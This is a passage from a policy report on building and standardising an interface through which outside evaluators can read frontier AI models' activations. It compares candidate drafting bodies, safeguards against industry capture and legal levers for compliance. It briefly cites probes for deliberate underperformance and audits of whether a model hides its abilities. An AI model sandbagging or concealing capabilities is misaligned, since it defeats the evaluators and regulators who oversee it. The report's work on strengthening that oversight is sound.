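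In the pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), evaluators sent confidential test prompts and received text. They didn't read activations, take gradients or steer the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity. The pilot is strong evidence that a developer will run an outside group's software next to a closed model, but it provides almost no evidence that a developer will let outsiders study the model's internals.

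The two kinds of software could work together. An evaluator could submit an intervention graph as its code, and PySyft could return only the probe's scores. Nobody has published a test of this combination on a closed model.

### What these communities lack

Open-source communities work fast. NNsight's maintainers published ten releases between 29 September 2025 and 13 January 2026, and the first full version of vLLM Hook came about eight months after the initial report on it. By comparison, SC 42's fastest standard took 33 months. The communities' drafts are working code, so an evaluator can find a fault by running it and propose a fix the same day. NNsight's developers presented their design on PyTorch's public developer forum, in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, where the people it would affect could object.

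Fast releases also break existing code. One of those ten removed a setting, so users who relied on it had to edit their programs. That is tolerable in a laboratory, but an evaluator that wants to compare a developer's models over three years needs calls that stay the same. Larson promises that code written for TransformerLens 3.0 will keep working throughout the 3.x series, and a research interface would need at least that guarantee.

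These projects depend on a few people. In 2025 the maintainers of TransformerLens asked the public for $10,000 to pay their main developer, Bryce Meyer, for two months, plus $3,000 for a second contributor. A supporter commenting on the Manifund request, *transformerlens bridge funding*, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from METR and Apollo Research. Meyer later needed to step back, and Larson took over in February 2026. The handover went well enough for version 3.0 to come out two months later, but Larson already knew Meyer from an earlier job, and a project can't count on finding a successor that way.

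NDIF has larger and more stable support, from the US National Science Foundation, though a change in the agency's priorities could still end the service. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF's use of DeltaAI, a publicly funded computing cluster. interp-engine depends on Neuronpedia, and vLLM Hook would probably suffer if IBM lost interest. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of OpenMined's evaluation work, but Google, Microsoft and Meta also paid for early work on PySyft, so Google helped fund software that outsiders later used to test its model. Anyone can inspect PySyft's code, which limits the risk from this funding, but a funder could still influence which features are built first.

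Open-source communities also have limited experience with frontier systems. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. Tools now run on far larger open models, but most of their maintainers have never seen a leading developer's serving software and could easily write a rule that it could not support.

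Open-source projects also can't force a developer to do anything. In ordinary open-source work, the right to fork partly makes up for the lack of votes and appeals, because unhappy users can leave and take the code with them. That right helps much less here. If Developer B removed all but the last token's activations from its version of the interface, evaluators could write a better version within a week, but they couldn't install it on B's servers.

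### How the internet's protocols beat ISO's

An informal technical community outdid a formal standards body in setting the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became those rules, TCP/IP. ISO started work on a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977 and published its basic model in 1984. Governments favoured OSI, and a US rule of 1988 required federal agencies to specify it when buying network products from August 1990.

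The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in January 1986, took over the development of TCP/IP. Anyone could take part, the documents were free, and engineers tested ideas on working networks before adopting them as standards. The University of California, Berkeley, had been distributing TCP/IP with its version of Unix since 1983, so by then many universities had it.

In 1992 the internet's senior board proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on an OSI protocol. Engineers objected so strongly that the board backed down, and the IETF reduced the board's power over standards. At the IETF's meeting that July, David Clark described the community's belief in "rough consensus and running code". The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

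The IETF requires a mature standard to have at least two independent implementations that work together, which is its best lesson for a research interface. For activations, the equivalent would be two separately written interfaces that return the same numbers for the same open model.

However, TCP/IP succeeded partly because the US Defense Department backed it. The department paid for much of the early work, made TCP/IP its standard in 1982, and required every computer on its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to it by 1 January 1983. Computers that hadn't switched lost their connection. After that, each new user made the network more valuable to the others. Developers gain no such benefit from a shared research interface, and no customer has yet required them to offer one.

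### How SPDX became an ISO/IEC standard

SPDX shows that a community can also work with ISO. It is a format for listing the components of software with their origins and licences. Companies wanted one because they used each other's open-source code and had to keep track of the licence terms. A group hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, began developing SPDX in 2010.

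| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | The community publishes version 1.0 |
| May 2015 | Version 2.0 |
| October 2020 | The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, submits version 2.2.1 through the Publicly Available Specification route |
| August 2021 | ISO and the IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 5962:2021 |
| April 2024 | The community publishes version 3.0 |

The formal stage took only ten months because the community had already spent ten years drafting and using the format. After approval, the ISO/IEC text fell behind the community's work, and it still described version 2.2.1 when version 3.0 came out with a substantially new structure. Approval also did not displace a rival format, CycloneDX. In July 2021 the US Commerce Department listed both formats as suitable for the component lists the government wanted from its software suppliers, and in 2024 another standards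 body, Ecma International, approved CycloneDX.

SPDX had a legal organisation that could own and submit its text, and NNsight and TransformerLens would need one too. vLLM may offer a way to get one. Since May 2025 it has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, which, like SPDX, is part of the Linux Foundation. A group there could write a specification for reading activations and later propose it to SC 42 through the new adoption process. The foundation's members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, so evaluators would need a real say in the drafting before the text went to ISO.

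## Dividing the work and getting developers to comply

A community wrote the SPDX format, and a formal committee later approved it as an ISO/IEC standard. Roberts and Ziosi want a similar division of labour for advanced AI in general, with formal bodies keeping to settled, "trailing-edge" issues and faster partners writing the detailed specifications. They contrast AI with shipping containers, which a manufacturer can build and test from a standard that gives only dimensions and performance. A standard for testing AI needs a further, more detailed document to supplement it, because the methods change faster than a formal committee can vote on them.

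Roberts and Ziosi considered two other arrangements. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did with internet protocols. They doubt this would work for AI safety rules, because companies seldom adopt such rules without outside pressure and governments already use the formal bodies to help apply it. Alternatively, the formal bodies could use their fast-track procedures more often. That would weaken the consensus that makes their standards valuable, and the bodies would still be slower than an AI institute.

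Both objections apply to research interfaces too. But dividing the work among more bodies would worsen two existing problems unless each body builds on the others' documents instead of publishing rival ones. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees already felt overwhelmed by overlapping standards and near-standards, and a company with several to choose from can pick the most lenient.

### Who would do what

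For each of the four jobs, the proposal below names a lead body, a reviewer with knowledge the lead lacks, and a document to pass on.

| Job | Lead | Reviewer | Document handed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and access levels | SC 42 | The AI Evaluator Forum | A glossary that lists what each access level includes |
| Calls and data formats | An open-source working group | The UK institute and developers' serving engineers | A specification with working software and a conformance test |
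| Security and export limits | The US Center and the UK institute | Outside cybersecurity specialists and academic users | A security profile with limits for each kind of access |
| Terms of service | The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum, jointly | A government buyer or regulator | A model contract |

The vocabulary suits SC 42 because the terms should change slowly and lawyers in many countries will rely on them. The committee has few people who test frontier models, so evaluators should check that each definition would settle a real dispute, such as whether read-only access to one layer is AL2 or AL3. Hurel and colleagues also want a shared framework that matches access to the purpose of each test, which the vocabulary could include. For example, a probe for deliberate underperformance needs read access to activations, while a test of whether someone could remove a model's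 safety training needs fine-tuning access.

The maintainers of NNsight, vLLM-Lens and similar tools are the people best able to write the calls. They would need a legal home, perhaps the PyTorch Foundation, and engineers from at least two developers to tell them what a production system can't do. The maintainers should also supply a reference implementation, which is working software that shows how the specification should behave. Programmers could run it to settle ambiguities in the written specification, such as how layers are numbered.

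The two government institutes have broken into developers' products, so they have a good idea of how someone might attack an interface. Hurel and colleagues' list of security controls helps to show what the institutes' work should cover. In that list, the developer alone is responsible for every technical control, such as an environment that blocks export, and both sides are responsible for every contractual control, such as a duty to report a breach. The technical controls belong in the security profile and the contractual ones in the model contract.

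Their risk ratings also suggest that the first edition of the profile could cover only read access. They consider write access to internals the most dangerous kind, because an intruder could use it to tamper with the model directly. Steering would deserve its own rating later, because unlike fine-tuning it doesn't change the weights.

Developers and evaluators should write the terms of service together. The Frontier Model Forum would give evaluators the minimum access they need and let the developer decide what that is. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. A joint contract could include both principles and name an arbitrator to decide within ten working days what access is sufficient when the two sides disagree. Both sides have a reason to agree on a contract,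 since Charnock and colleagues expect common protocols to reduce the time spent negotiating each evaluation.

### Scoring the candidates

Someone who wanted a single body to write the calls and formats could score the candidates on the five tests. The scores below, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are only illustrative. They are rough judgements of each body's record, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point.

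| Candidate | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed | Resistance to capture | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| NIST and the US Center | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| UK institute | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Developers' forum | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Open-source communities | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

SC 42's 1 for speed reflects its slow record, and the open-source communities' 1 for power reflects their lack of control over developers' servers.

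Each total is a weighted sum of the five test scores. The weights add up to 10, so the highest possible total is 50. With equal weights of 2, the open-source communities get 2 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 1) = 34. The "legitimacy first" column gives legitimacy a weight of 5, resistance to capture 2, and the other tests 1 each. The "adoption first" column gives power a weight of 5, competence 2, and the others 1 each.

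| Candidate | Equal weights | Legitimacy first | Adoption first | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 26 | **36** | 23 | 1 |
| NIST and the US Center | 28 | 28 | 29 | **2** |
| UK institute | 32 | 27 | 29 | **2** |
| Developers' forum | 32 | 21 | **41** | 1 |
| Open-source communities | **34** | 33 | 25 | 1 |

Each set of weights produces a different winner. When legitimacy counts most, SC 42 comes first and the developers' forum last. The forum comes first, by 12 points, when adoption counts most, and SC 42 comes last with equal weights. A legislator who plans to cite the text in a law could reasonably choose the legitimacy weights, while an evaluator who wants activations next year might prefer the adoption weights. Because the totals depend heavily on what the person choosing the weights wants, that person should publish them before anyone fills in the scores.

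Judging each body by its lowest score changes the result again. NIST and the UK institute tie for first, each with a lowest score of 2. If the second-lowest score breaks the tie, NIST wins by 3 to 2, although it doesn't win under any of the weightings.

The two rules disagree because a sum lets a strength make up for a weakness. The open-source communities' 5 for speed offsets their 1 for power, but a specification that appears quickly is useless to an evaluator if no developer installs it. The lowest-score rule is better when failing any one test would ruin the project. But it favours a body that is mediocre at everything, and a one-point change can overturn the result.

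The lowest-score rule also assumes that each body works alone. Suppose a government buyer required the open-source specification in its contracts, and this raised the communities' score for power from 1 to 4. Their lowest score would then be 3, the best lowest score of the five, and their total in the adoption column would rise from 25 to 40, one point behind the developers' forum. The main argument for dividing the work is that a partner can supply what the drafters lack. But a partner can also weaken the standard. If developers agreed to implement the specification only in return for control of its text, its score for resistance to capture would drop to 1, the same as theirs.

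### A timetable

This timetable is also an example. It starts on the day the working group begins work on a draft that anyone can read and comment on.

| Step | Length | Finished by | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open draft and comments | 3 months | Month 3 | NIST is allowing about three months for comments on its uplift draft |
| Trial with two developers | 6 months | Month 9 | A guess, to cover writing code, agreeing contracts and running real evaluations |
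| Conformance test | 2 months | Month 11 | Neuronpedia has already compared tools' outputs on more than 50 open models |
| Government profile | 3 months | Month 14 | The institutes' network published its consensus about two months after meeting |
| ISO submission | 1 month | Month 15 | The text is finished and needs only a sponsor and the paperwork |

ISO's adoption process then needs at least 16 weeks of ballots and up to six weeks for publication, so the earliest realistic finish is month 20. SPDX spent ten months in its formal stage, and at that pace the standard would appear in month 25. If the work began in January 2027, the government profile would be ready in February 2028 and the ISO standard between August 2028 and January 2029. Evaluators could use the interface long before the ISO standard is published, because the trial and the profile don't depend on ISO.

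The six-month estimate for the trial is the least certain figure because it depends on recruiting two developers who have no obligation to take part. Any delay in recruiting them would push back every later step.

New models will arrive much faster than this. Hurel and colleagues' report from May gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models. OpenAI's playbook that month already described tests of GPT-5.5, and by late September the UK institute was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A developer in the trial that released a model every three months would release two during the trial and five before the ISO submission.

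The parts of the standard should therefore have different revision schedules:

- The list of places in a model from which an evaluator can read would need an update within weeks of a new architecture.
- The fields that report the model version, any quantization and the reasoning settings could change every three months.
- The security profile would need a review every six months, and an immediate one after a successful attack.
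- The model contract could last a year.
- The glossary could last three years or more.

Conformance results would go out of date fastest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A conformance certificate should likewise name the version of the serving software and expire when the developer changes that software. Repeated testing need not be a burden, because an outsider could run the test automatically every night.

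### Safeguards against capture

Five rules would make it harder for developers to weaken the specification:

1. A cap on developers' votes, so that the companies can't pass or block a rule by themselves.
2. Paid seats for evaluators and academics, so that corporate employees aren't the only people with time to write drafts.
3. Public drafts and objections, so that nobody can remove a requirement without others noticing.
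4. Conformance tests run by someone other than the developer, so that no company certifies its own interface.
5. A revision deadline, so that a weak early rule doesn't survive because nobody can agree on a replacement.

If a panel has 12 votes and needs eight to pass a proposal, any five can block it. Developers with four votes could neither pass nor block a proposal without an ally. Evaluators should have the same limit.

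Deciding who counts as a developer is harder. A consultancy that earns half its income from a developer may well vote like one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) offers a useful test. When the European Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A panel that treated every such contract as disqualifying might lose METR and Apollo Research, which have tested OpenAI's models. It would be better to make members disclose their contracts and count as developers only those who depend heavily on such a contract.

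Paying for seats creates a similar problem if the money comes from developers. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and for people from the Global South, but found few examples. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would separate the payer from the recipient by sending developers' payments to private auditors through a fund run by the regulator. It would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from any one developer. A foundation could run such a fund for the panel and choose who receives the grants. ARI would also rotate auditors periodically. Rotation would suit the people who run conformance tests better than the drafters, who need time to learn the subject and the procedures.

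Roberts and Ziosi describe pilots in which NIST and the UK's AI Standards Hub invited more people to comment on draft standards, but some civil society participants doubted they would have real influence without full participation. The panel should therefore have to answer each substantial objection in writing before it votes. The written replies would show whether the drafters based a limit on a measurement or only on a developer's claim.

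ARI's plan for testing is also worth copying. Under that plan, if enough private auditors became available, the developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Adding a second conformance tester would cost little, because the test is automatic, and would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient tester.

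ARI would review safety standards on a fixed cycle and never let them fall below a level already set, but the law itself would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. For a voluntary interface, the exemptions should expire rather than the interface, because developers that disliked the interface could wait for it to lapse. If permission to return only the last token lasted 12 months unless the panel renewed it, a deadlock would end the exemption. Developers would have to argue for keeping it, and evaluators would not need a majority to remove it.

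### What could make developers implement it

These safeguards protect the text, but developers could still ignore the standard. Several laws and proposals might change that, though most require disclosure or audits rather than access to model internals.

| Lever | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Access to internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Not clearly |
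| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The access that the Commission specifies for an evaluation | Yes, but only for the Commission and its experts |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No, disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No, disclosure only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audits | Not in itself, because it requires an audit |
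| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and external audits, and board oversight | Not in itself, because it calls for audits |
| Procurement terms | Up to each buyer | Whatever the contract says | Only if the buyer asks for it |
| Amodei's proposal | Outline of a law | Evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's | Probably, but from inside the company |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues write that access can count as "appropriate" under the Code if it is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. A developer could therefore argue that AL1, which gives no access to the model's internals, is enough. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*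 says a signatory can also do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

However, the state of the art changes. If two developers gave evaluators access to their models' activations in a trial, others would find it harder to argue that access through prompts alone was appropriate. This would help spread the interface, but it would also give a cautious developer a reason to stay out of the trial, since taking part could raise what regulators expect of it later.

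The AI Act itself gives the Commission much stronger powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says the July regulation entered into force on 10 August. Under that regulation, the Commission may demand, among other things, access to source code, weights and the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have.

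Each demand must specify the technical means of access, and it may set minimum speeds. The Commission could save itself work by naming a published version of the interface and requiring the developer to pass its conformance test. The Commission may also order a developer to switch off logs of the Commission's activity, whereas Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions to guard against theft. Their advice concerns private evaluators and researchers, not regulators, so the two don't conflict in law. But an interface that served both groups would need logging that the developer can turn off for the Commission and keep on for everyone else.

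Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, and they must keep what they learn confidential, so a doctoral student gains nothing from it directly. But once a developer had built the calls for the Commission, it could offer them to others at much lower cost.

The American state laws are weaker. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. ARI complains that the state laws require companies to publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing the frameworks are adequate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says its own proposal, under which developers would regularly engage independent evaluators, goes further than California and New York law. California's SB 53 could help indirectly,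 because it lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A developer would therefore find it harder to abandon a research interface it had promised in its framework.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check many safety practices through documents and interviews alone, so the audits would encourage developers to adopt the interface only if auditors required evidence from model internals for certain claims, such as that a model doesn't hide its abilities. The government profile could give auditors a common way to request that evidence if it were ready early in 2028.

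The White House accord has the same gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. A binding version would increase demand for auditors, but someone would still have to decide what they could see.

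Procurement could work sooner than a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements when they buy AI, with especially strong ones for uses such as health and defence. An agency could go further and write the interface into the contract. The supplier would have to provide a named version of the interface on the model the agency buys, give a list of outside evaluators access to it, and pass the conformance test after each change to its serving software. But few companies sell frontier models, so an agency that badly needs one may drop the clause during negotiations. Suppliers would find the clause harder to refuse if several agencies used it.

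Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company. Anthropic has already begun embedding evaluators voluntarily, a commitment Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and could watch models in training and question staff.

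Embedded evaluators might get deeper access than any research interface would provide, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report it. Without a shared interface, evaluators at different companies would use each company's private tools, and nobody could compare their results. A law on embedded evaluators could solve this by requiring every company to support the same interface calls. It would need a separate provision for academics, who want to pursue their own questions without working inside a company.

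Congress may be more receptive to such a law from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have backed calls for a bill, though the White House may resist one. The law's details would also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a different federal proposal, which would require the US Center to evaluate models before release. The Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if the Center missed the deadline.

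A right to study internals could fail in the same way if a developer spent most of the evaluation period fixing a broken interface and then released the model on schedule. The law should start the evaluation period only when the interface passes its conformance test, and pause it whenever the interface goes down.
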